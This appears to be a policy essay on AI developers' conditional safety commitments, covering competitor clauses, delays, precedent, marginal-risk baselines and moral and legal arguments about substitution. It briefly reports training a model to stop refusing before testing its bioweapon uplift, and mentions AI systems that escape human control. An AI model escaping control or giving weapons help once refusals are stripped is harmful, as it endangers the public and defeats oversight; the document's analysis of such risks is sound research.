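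Better information would make either kind of clause more useful. OpenAI and Anthropic have already collaborated on evaluations. OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026 with *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, which proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that all the leading laboratories would share these limits, and that each would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing a limit. OpenAI argues that without shared rules cautious companies will be left behind, and says its own pause in September did real harm to its competitive position.

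OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If companies reported it honestly, a common score would make it easier to see who was ahead. But it would be a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and it would not measure safeguards. OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies stayed within it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

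### Whether the next promise is believable

A conditional promise influences rivals only if they believe it, and Anthropic has already abandoned an earlier promise. Critics say that a company which drops a firm commitment when it becomes hard to keep makes all such commitments less credible, including the new ones. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had understood its promise to pause as binding and the company had not corrected them. GovAI also worries that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

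Even a modest loss of trust could change what a rival does. In the two-player dyke game, building is worthwhile only if you think your neighbour is more than 50% likely to build. A rival that once thought Anthropic 60% likely to keep its word, and now thinks it 45% likely, would stop building even if nothing else had changed.

Anthropic also gave up a strong signal by making the change. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and GovAI thinks it could have prompted governments and other companies to act. Publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptably high but justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect.

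Defenders reply that the old promise was worth less than it seemed. According to GovAI, Anthropic had three options if it could not provide adequate protections in time. It could pause and fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. It could keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more openness in exchange. GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to prefer the last option. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would bring heavy burdens.

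This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty but a weaker one of its credibility. If the 2023 promise was never likely to be kept, most outsiders could not have known that at the time, and they have much the same difficulty judging Appendix A. Anthropic can change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. It revised version 3 four times in its first five months. Two of those revisions changed the definition of automated AI research, which determines when Anthropic's duties to delay apply.

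The new policy does give outsiders more to check. Anthropic must publish a report on its risks every three to six months, show the full text to at least 200 employees, and have a third party review about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. But that reviewer does not judge whether the models are safe. An outside review of the risk analysis is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. GovAI complains that Anthropic still judges its own work.

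GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum staffing level or budget for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. These would burden Anthropic much less than a pause, so it would have less reason to abandon them when competition increased. Outsiders could also more easily see whether it had kept them.

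## The case that restraint still buys time, precedent and information

Some critics of the substitution argument accept that restraint should be judged by the difference it makes, but think it makes more difference than the argument implies. A developer that holds back may delay dangerous users from getting a capability. It may also set an example that rivals and legislators copy, and warn people who can prepare.

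### How capabilities spread

Holding back gains time only if one developer has a dangerous capability before the others. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this is usually so. They treat a model's performance *p* as the result of two conversions:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing for training. The function *f*ₕ turns that money into computing, and *f*ₐ turns the computing into performance. Over time, chips get cheaper, so the same money buys more computing, and training methods improve, so the same computing produces better performance.

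A given level of performance therefore becomes cheaper to reach. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same budget also buys a better model than before, so the biggest spenders move ahead while smaller companies reach the level they have left. New capabilities tend to appear first at the best-resourced developers, then at companies with moderate budgets, and eventually among individuals. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a very expensive model in 2020. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that, four years later, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing.

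The pattern has exceptions. If extra performance stops being useful, the leaders gain nothing by improving further and the others catch up. Some specialised models also need little computing from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

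The theory also explains the gap between a leader and a small company better than the gap between two leaders with similar budgets. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a capability adds *h* to the chance of a catastrophe in each month that it is available without strong protections, and restraint postpones this by *m* months. Preparation during the delay may also lower the monthly hazard to *h*′. If the delay keeps the hazard at this lower level for *L* months when it would otherwise have been *h*, the total risk averted is roughly

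*V* = *hm* + (*h* − *h*′)*L*

The first term is the risk avoided while the capability is unavailable, and the second is the lasting benefit of being better prepared. The invented figures below assume that the hazard starts at 1 in 1,000 per month and that a rival releases an equivalent model after three months. Risks are given as chances per 1,000.

| Defenders | Monthly hazard after the delay | Months for which the delay keeps it lower | Averted by waiting | Averted by preparation | Total |
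|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Active, with defences that would otherwise have come two years later | 0.5 | 24 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Active, but just as quick after an immediate release | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Preparation is worth more than waiting when its benefit lasts longer than the delay divided by the fraction by which the hazard falls. If defenders halve the hazard, the benefit of a three-month delay has to last more than six months. If they reduce it by only a tenth, the benefit has to last more than 30 months.

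The last row shows that defenders who would have done the same work just as fast after a release gain only the three months of waiting. Showing a larger benefit requires evidence that the delay let defenders do something they would otherwise have done late or not at all, not just that they were busy during it.

A developer that withholds a model from the public can still share it with those who need to prepare for the danger. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, selected technology partners could use the model to prepare before less careful developers had anything similar.

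A precautionary designation may be a false alarm, in which case waiting prevents no harm. The defences prepared in the meantime can still be useful when a later model does have the capability.

The length of a restriction can be a poor guide to *m*. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only two or three days, partly because other research continues. A waiting period before each new model can be used for research on its successors gains more, because it recurs with every model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised to try would postpone it by 37 days. Both delays are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

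The delay could also be longer than a rival's current lag behind the leader suggests. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower progress in the United States would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distil or steal.

### Adaptation buffers

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it.

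Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. A policy aimed at the most advanced models only has to track a few enormous computing clusters. But the ability to help a novice make smallpox is a fixed threshold, and once one developer has reached it, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Toner says a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years. Controls would then have to become increasingly invasive even as they became less effective. She still supports short delays, because they lengthen the buffer between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available.

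The buffer also grows if people see the capability coming sooner. A precautionary designation can therefore lengthen the buffer at both ends, because the restriction delays wide access and the announcement lets people start preparing when the developer first suspects the danger, before there is proof.

An early start matters more in biology than in software. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, so even a three-month delay may be enough for the most urgent repairs. For biology, Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many strains. Much of that would take years. A developer that waited for proof that its model could help to make a weapon might leave too little time for any of it.

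Bernardi and colleagues divide defenders' work into avoidance, defence and remedy. If hackers want to attack a power grid, avoidance means deterring them or making an attack harder to attempt, for example by detecting intrusions and punishing those responsible. Defence means stopping the attempts that still happen, perhaps with AI tools that find weaknesses before the hackers do. Remedy means having spare equipment and repair plans, so that a successful attack does not become a catastrophe. If each kind of work independently removed a fifth of the remaining risk, together they would remove almost half (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). Halving the hazard, as in the table, therefore does not require any one kind of work to be perfect.

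But for some dangers there may be no good defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable biological model may not find a cure for something a weaker model helped design. Toner admits that the buffer might be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse and is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

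Developers are mostly the ones who have to use the time to address that risk. Amodei wants a slowdown now but thinks it would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those weak models for this purpose to learning human psychology from bacteria.

### How restraint sets a precedent

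Amodei describes the spread of good practice as a "Race to the Top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to draw the rest of the industry towards them, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

The first step is to show that a safeguard is affordable. Before anyone has tried it, a rival can say that it would cost too much or drive customers away, and may sincerely believe this. That objection weakens once a competitor has used the safeguard on a commercial product and stayed in business, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. But the example will persuade a rival only if the developer discloses what the safeguard cost and the rival expects similar costs. A company that publishes its models' weights would learn little from ASL-3's filters, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

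A developer that also publishes its methods makes the safeguard easier for others to build, because they can start from a working design. Companies sometimes respond to a rival's disclosure with their own. After OpenAI published figures on how well successive models predicted text, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's equivalent "in kind", although laboratories rarely share such data. This disclosure was easy to match, though, and neither company had to hold back a product.

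Rivals that don't copy a developer's restraint can lose recruits and customers. Amodei says that customers and the media, as well as recruits, sometimes put pressure on rivals. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the dyke game, an islander whose neighbour builds gains 1 by building and 1.5 by shirking. If shirking also loses the islander recruits and customers worth 0.6, its value falls to 0.9, and building becomes the better choice as long as the neighbour builds too. This pressure works only on companies that compete for the same recruits and customers, and only if those people can tell which companies are really careful.

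Observers may find it difficult to tell whether a developer's restraint is sincere. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard it is to signal good conduct without behaving well. A safety policy is easy to publish, whereas withholding a finished model gives up revenue. A 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends signals that leave the sender worse off, either immediately or if it breaks its word. Even these signals can mislead. A company that lacked the computing power to offer a model to everyone could withhold it for that reason and call the decision a safety measure.

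Legislation could reach companies that ignore all these pressures. An existing practice gives legislators wording to start from and some evidence that companies can comply. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy helped inform the EU's Code of Practice and two state laws on large AI developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, though this is its own assessment of its influence. The requirement it describes is modest. Developers must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but they don't have to withhold a model. Legislators would have to go much further to require restraint itself, and Anthropic concedes that governments have moved slowly.

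If rivals do follow the precedent, the delay also lasts longer. In the earlier example, the delay ended after three months because a rival released its model. If that rival copies the restriction and nobody else can match the model for a year, the delay lasts 12 months, and waiting alone averts 12 in 1,000 instead of 3. Even a 25% chance that the rival follows raises the expected figure to 5.25. Rivals can also copy a bad example, as GovAI feared when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

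### Who learns from a designation

Governments and defenders can learn from a designation that a danger has arrived, or soon will, before they learn it from an attack. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how Anthropic's stated concerns about Mythos set off a media frenzy, which the Trump administration's response intensified.

A designation is weaker evidence of danger if the developer makes designations readily. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and know that the developer would designate 90% of dangerous models. If it would also designate half of all harmless ones, a designation should raise their estimate only to 44%. If it would designate just a tenth of the harmless ones, their estimate should rise to 79%. Anthropic had already decided to protect its next top model whether or not this proved necessary,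 so outsiders could learn rather little from the ASL-3 label on Claude Opus 4. They could learn much more from the test results the company published.

A warning is useful only if people can act on it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders benefit if they did not already know of the danger, if a solution exists, and if they can spread it at reasonable cost. Software flaws often meet these conditions, but flaws in mechanical locks may not. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that many misuses of AI will be hard to fix, like the lock flaw, because they exploit ingrained habits such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

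A public designation also informs attackers and rivals. Shevlane and Dafoe expect published knowledge to be most useful to people who have the skill to use it but could not have discovered it themselves. A designation contains no instructions for making a weapon, so an amateur gains little beyond learning which model to try to steal or trick. A rival developer may gain more, because it learns that the capability is achievable.

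The risk of disclosure grows with the amount of detail. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a security flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about, and who could have exploited it well before a public fix was available. A developer can probably announce that its model is good at finding flaws without giving much away, but hints about which programs contain them are more dangerous.

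Governments also have to respond sensibly, and they may not. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release on 9 June 2026. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three weeks later, and calls its approach volatile. If companies expect sudden orders whenever they admit a model is dangerous, they will have a reason to admit less.

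### When restraint gains nothing

Restraint can fail to buy any useful time, precedent or information, in which case the cautious developer gives up revenue for nothing. In one such case, a rival publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model in the same week. The rival does not compete with the cautious developer for staff or customers, and its government has no interest in copying foreign rules. Everyone already expected models to reach this level, and nobody could build a defence in time.

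Close rivals make some of these failures more likely, because they shorten the delay and their own releases soon reveal what the designation would have revealed. But developers close in capability often compete for the same recruits and customers, and many are subject to the same laws, so a precedent is most likely to spread where the delay is shortest. A developer with a long lead can gain time and give a useful warning even if nobody follows its example.

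## The case that a developer stays responsible even if others would act

A contract killer can't excuse a murder by saying that the client would otherwise have hired someone else. Some critics think a developer's appeal to its rivals is no better. Even if a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model and holding back would change nothing, they argue, that doesn't settle what the developer may do or what it must answer for afterwards.

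The example of the killer comes from the moral philosopher Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Glover points out that the excuse that someone else would do it anyway would defend almost any wicked job, since somebody will always take it. Yet he finds the excuse very hard to refute, especially for people who judge actions by their consequences, partly because it covers several situations.

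| Situation | Philosophers' example | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A chemist refuses a job in a weapons laboratory and another chemist takes it | A developer withholds a model and dangerous users turn to a rival's |
| Duplication | Two people shoot the same victim at once, and either shot would have killed | Two developers release equally dangerous models in the same week |
| Accumulation | A hundred bandits each take one bean from every villager's plate | Many developers each weaken a safeguard slightly |

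### The chemist and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case of replacement comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain of living on his wife's earnings is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to someone without his scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

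A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, would tell George to accept. Bernard Williams thinks this is wrong. On the utilitarian view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George's opposition to these weapons then becomes one preference among many, which he must set aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more welfare overall. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity because it separates him from the convictions his actions come from.

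George's refusal makes the outcome worse. His case therefore resembles the one Anthropic warns about, in which it pauses and less careful developers set the pace. If Bernard Williams is right about George, a developer could accept that warning and still be entitled to refuse.

But the argument is about a person with convictions around which they have built their life. A company has no such convictions, so the argument applies better to a researcher deciding whether to work on a model than to the company deciding whether to release it. Bernard Williams also doesn't think that people should always refuse. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept. He suggests that one possible difference is that the people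 at risk are standing in front of Jim. A developer deciding whether to release a model can seldom identify the people the release would save or endanger.

He also insists that if Jim refuses, Jim has not made the soldiers shoot. Similarly, a developer that withholds a model has not made its rival release one. On this view, the rival is to blame for its own release, but it remains unclear how much a developer should sacrifice to prevent a harm that others would cause.

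### Clean hands at others' expense

The consequentialist reply is strongest when restraint achieves nothing and harms other people. Suppose a rival already offers an equally dangerous model, so withholding a new one would not change the chance of an attack. If the new model would help doctors save 500 people this year whom they could not save with the rival's model, withholding it would result in those 500 deaths.

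Glover objects to what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Someone who follows the principle when the consequences favour acting keeps their own hands clean, but other people will probably suffer for it. Glover compares such a person to the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel tries to pull out of a lake of fire with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks and she falls back into the lake.

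Bernard Williams replies in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, that Glover's charge of self-indulgence fits only a particular motive. A man may sacrifice a great deal because he loves Isolde or because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan, and only the second motive is self-indulgent. A developer that withholds a model because people might die is thinking about those people, but one that mainly wants to look responsible is open to the charge. Williams's reply defends the sincere developer's motive but doesn't change the outcome for the 500 patients, who still die.

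More practically, developers are seldom sure that restraint would achieve nothing, whereas both philosophers discuss cases in which the agent knows what will happen after a refusal. Bernard Williams adds that the more horrible an act is, the more probable the good outcome must be to justify it. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are very high. A nuclear engineer may reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million.

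Even a small chance that no rival has an equivalent model can matter. In the earlier invented example, the new model would add 10 in 1,000 to the year's chance of an attack if no rival had an equivalent, and nothing if one did. If the developer is 90% sure that a rival has one, withholding the model lowers the chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000 on average. If an attack would kill a million people, that averts 1,000 expected deaths, twice the 500 patients lost by withholding. If there is only an even chance that the model is dangerous at all, as there may be with a precautionary designation, withholding averts 500 expected deaths, the same as the number of patients lost.

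Glover responds to the case of the weapons chemist mainly by pointing to side effects. A chemist who refuses the job can look for more useful research. Refusing on principle may also slightly discredit weapons work among other scientists, and it lets him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. A chemist who takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible would have to keep up a pretence for years, and the dishonesty might spread to the rest of his life. Similarly, a developer that sells a model it considers dangerous will find it harder to persuade governments that such models need regulation.

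These side effects don't always decide the matter. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. He contrasts this scientist with Bertrand Russell, whose example could have influenced many people. Bernard Williams dismissed the effect of George's example partly because George was not a public figure. A leading AI company is much closer to Russell than to George in public prominence, so its example could matter a good deal.

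### Two killers and one victim

Parfit considers a case in which X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, even though each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. On this view, two developers who release equally dangerous models in the same week both act wrongly, even though neither has a reason to hold back alone under the maximum-risk formula.

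Parfit then defines the group as the smallest set of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. He tests this with a case in which X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will cause a painful death within minutes. In one version, Y kills the victim painlessly before the poison works, and would have done so even without the poison. X and Y are then both responsible. In another version, Y kills the victim to save somebody else's life, and only because the victim is already dying. X alone is then the real murderer, because Y would have done nothing without the poison.

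The same distinction can separate an honest use of a competitor clause from a dishonest one. A developer that relaxes its safeguards only because a rival's equally dangerous model is already available, and that does some good by relaxing them, resembles Y in the second version. A developer that would have relaxed them anyway, and uses the rival as an excuse, resembles Y in the first. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart because both would give the same explanation.

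The excuse that others would act anyway also weakens when rivals use it about each other. Suppose developers A and C each say they would hold back if the other did. If both mean it, and each can see what the other is doing, either could prevent both releases by holding back first. Neither can then claim that its release made no difference.

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky doubts that Parfit's principle is enough. She asks why people whose acts make no difference should count as part of the group that does the harm. In one of her examples, adapted from Parfit, a thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. The victim ends up in agony but can't feel any single turn, so each torturer can claim to be outside the harmful group. A principle that simply assumes they belong to the group doesn't explain what they did wrong.

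Nefsky takes one attempt to fill the gap from Christopher Kutz, who argues that people are accountable for a joint project they intentionally join. If your friend spreads a picnic blanket over somebody's flower bed while you fetch the drinks, you did nothing wrong, but you may still owe the gardener an apology or some compensation. Competing developers don't have a joint project of this kind, because each is trying to beat the others. Kutz's account would fit them better if they agreed on a common safety standard and then relaxed it together. Even then, as Nefsky notes, someone can be accountable for a harm without having acted wrongly.

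### When each contribution is small

Glover's example of the bandits shows what is wrong with ignoring small contributions to a harm. In their first raid, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Before the next raid they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes only one bean from every villager's plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits believe that none of them has done any real harm, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm.

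He applies this only to harms that come in degrees. In an election, a surplus vote for the winner changes nothing. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, deals with such thresholds by using probability. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases have no effect on the order, but one in 25 triggers the whole of it. A customer who doesn't know how many have sold should expect to cause one more chicken to be raised and killed. In general, if *n* people act, and together their acts do extra good *g* and extra harm *B*, the expected value of each act is

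(*g* − *B*)/*n*

If the acts together do more harm than good, each one is also bad on average.

Safeguards might have a threshold of this kind. Suppose ten developers use the same protection. If enough of them drop it, the rest will follow and 1,000 people will die, but nobody knows how many is enough. If each developer is equally likely to be the one that starts the collapse, each has a one-in-ten chance of causing 1,000 deaths by dropping the protection, or 100 deaths in expectation.

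That figure depends on each developer having about a one-in-ten chance of being the trigger. If everyone knows that the industry would tolerate three defections and that only one has happened, the next developer's chance is close to zero. Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) rejects this defence of consequentialism, which he attributes to Kagan, Parfit and others. Nefsky had already criticised it in a 2011 reply to Kagan. A blog post responding to her, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), argues that either many of the acts make very small differences or a few make large ones, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases.

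Kagan's calculation doesn't apply to George, because the laboratory employs one chemist whatever he decides. It may apply to more AI developers than the comparison with George suggests, because a rival can usually release its model whether or not the first developer does. Each release therefore tends to add to the number of dangerous models.

### When courts drop the "but for" test

People who sue for negligence must normally show that they would not have been harmed if the defendant had been careful. Applied strictly, this test would let both of Parfit's killers escape liability, since the victim would have died even if only one of them had acted. Courts therefore make exceptions.

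Williams and colleagues at GovAI give an example involving asbestos. A worker spends a career at five mines, and the asbestos exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without its contribution. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold each company liable for failing to protect its workers.

The leading English asbestos case, *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), dealt with a related problem. Several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and medical science could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that each employer could be held liable for materially increasing the risk. Otherwise a worker could have lost every claim because more than one employer had been careless.

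The comparison with AI works best when several models contributed to the harm. In GovAI's example, users make fake intimate images of one person with more than one company's model. A terrorist might also use two models, leaving investigators unable to say which gave the decisive help. The comparison is weaker for the usual substitution argument, in which the attacker used one developer's model and could have switched to another. The second model gave the attacker no help, whereas every mine in the mining example exposed the worker.

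Claimants would also face obstacles that the asbestos workers did not. Employers clearly owe their workers a duty of care, but it is less clear what a developer owes to strangers. An attack would be somebody else's deliberate crime, which courts often treat as a reason not to blame an earlier party. Even if a court dropped the "but for" test, claimants would still have to prove that the developer was careless. GovAI considers the legal risk real in principle but does not offer a full legal analysis.

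### A coal mine that another might replace

An Australian court considered the replacement argument in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019). A company that wanted to dig an open-cut mine in New South Wales for coal used in making steel argued that refusing permission would not reduce greenhouse gas emissions, because steelmakers would buy the coal elsewhere.

The judge, Brian Preston, rejected the substitution argument because the company had not shown that another mine would take this one's place. He also reasoned that a project's unacceptable effects do not become acceptable because a hypothetical project might have the same effects. He would have refused the mine for its effects on the landscape and the local community alone, so his ruling on emissions was not essential to the result. But in 2016, Queensland's Court of Appeal let stand a decision that had accepted the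 substitution argument for another large coal mine.

How well the factual objection applies to AI depends on timing. The first developer with a capability can only predict that rivals will match it, just as the mining company could only predict that others would supply the coal. Once anyone can download an equivalent model, the alternative already exists. The objection of principle still applies then, but only if the developer's model is unacceptable when judged by itself, a standard that people who measure risk against existing models would dispute.

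The harms also differ. Every extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to global warming, while a second model with the same dangerous ability may add little to the chance of an attack. Preston was also deciding whether to permit a project, not whether anyone owed compensation, so his reasoning would be more useful to a regulator that licenses AI models than to someone suing a developer after an attack.

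### Lowering a safeguard once judged necessary

A developer that relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are weaker may be in a worse legal position than one that never had any. Negligence law generally makes people liable only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Williams and colleagues argue that a company that has recognised a risk and guarded against it can hardly claim later that the risk was unforeseeable.

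A precautionary designation could be evidence that a developer foresaw a harm, even though it records only a suspicion. Suppose a developer reports in January that it can't rule out that its model would help someone make a weapon, and adds filters. In June a rival releases a similar model without filters, and the developer removes its own. If somebody then uses the developer's model in an attack, the January report will show that the company had foreseen this risk. The report would be less damaging to the company if it had removed the filters because new tests showed that the model couldn't help, as Anthropic said it might do with the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. A competitor clause, which Anthropic's policy also contained at the time, lets a company lower its safeguards without such evidence about its own model. OpenAI's clause would also require OpenAI to announce the change, which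 would give claimants a public record of the decision.

Courts often consider what is normal in an industry when they decide how much care was reasonable, so a rival's weaker safeguards might help the developer to show in its defence that it met the usual standard. But a court can also find that a whole industry was careless.

The risk of liability could also discourage companies from making designations, because a company that never writes down a suspicion leaves less evidence against itself. Avoiding blame this way would be risky, because after an attack the company would have to explain why it had not looked for a danger that its competitors were testing for and publishing reports about.

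## Which baseline added risk should be measured against

How much danger a model appears to add can depend on what its developer compares it with. In 2025 OpenAI tested its gpt-oss model on long questions about how to produce and release a biological agent. After extra training to stop it refusing, the model beat OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which was only about 20%, but scored about the same as three models that anyone could already download. The comparison with experts therefore suggests far more added danger than the comparison with existing models.

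### How marginal risk entered the debate

Transport engineers compared new systems with old ones long before AI developers did. European transport regulation has a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied similar reasoning to open-weight models. At the time, some people warned that these models could give accurate information about pandemic viruses, and others replied that the internet could too. Kapoor and colleagues thought such disputes dragged on because each side analysed a different part of the problem. They proposed six steps:

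1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out and their resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

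They then reached opposite conclusions about two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automatic tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no known case of an attacker automating the work with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000. But somebody could train a version of an open model to depict a particular person, and others could then use it with little skill, even on a phone.

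The result on software flaws describes early 2024 and rests on the assumption that defenders would keep having better access to the best tools than attackers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was in effect an attempt to keep that assumption true for a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Kapoor and colleagues left the choice of baseline open. An analyst could compare an open release with the status quo or with a hypothetical release of the same model through a company's own servers. The researchers also warned that their steps could not settle whether to release a model, because the steps leave out its benefits and any dangers that nobody has thought of.

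Competitor clauses go further, and Williams and colleagues point out how unusual such clauses are. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The nearest precedent they mention is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that several already study may add fairly little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

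### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) examines the choice between a pre-AI baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI one. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which type they use. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

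The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, described much the same choice between baselines in June 2025 but did not settle it. Its survey shows that one company can use both types of baseline, as Anthropic did when it combined its fixed 2023 baseline with a competitor clause.

The forum objects that a standard fixed in 2023 ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. Suppose that cheaper laboratory equipment alone raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 10 to 14 in 1,000, and that AI models then raise it to 20. Measuring against 2023 would attribute the whole increase of 10 in 1,000 to the models, although they add only 6 to the risk that would exist today without them.

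A developer can therefore avoid this objection by fixing the AI at a given date and letting everything else change. Anthropic does so in its current threshold for novel biological weapons, where the baseline is what a team could do "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". The name "pre-AI" fits this baseline only loosely, since GPT-4 came out in 2023. A trial can approximate the baseline by giving one group a new model and another group only older tools.

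### Ten small steps

Alaga and Chen mainly worry that, with post-AI baselines, every model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 10 in 1,000 without modern AI, and developers accept any release that adds no more than 3 in 1,000 to the risk from the models already available. If ten models come out one after another and each adds 2 in 1,000, every release is accepted, but the yearly chance of an attack rises to 30 in 1,000.

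| Release | Total risk afterwards (per 1,000) | Added against the post-AI baseline | Added against the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 2 | 20 |

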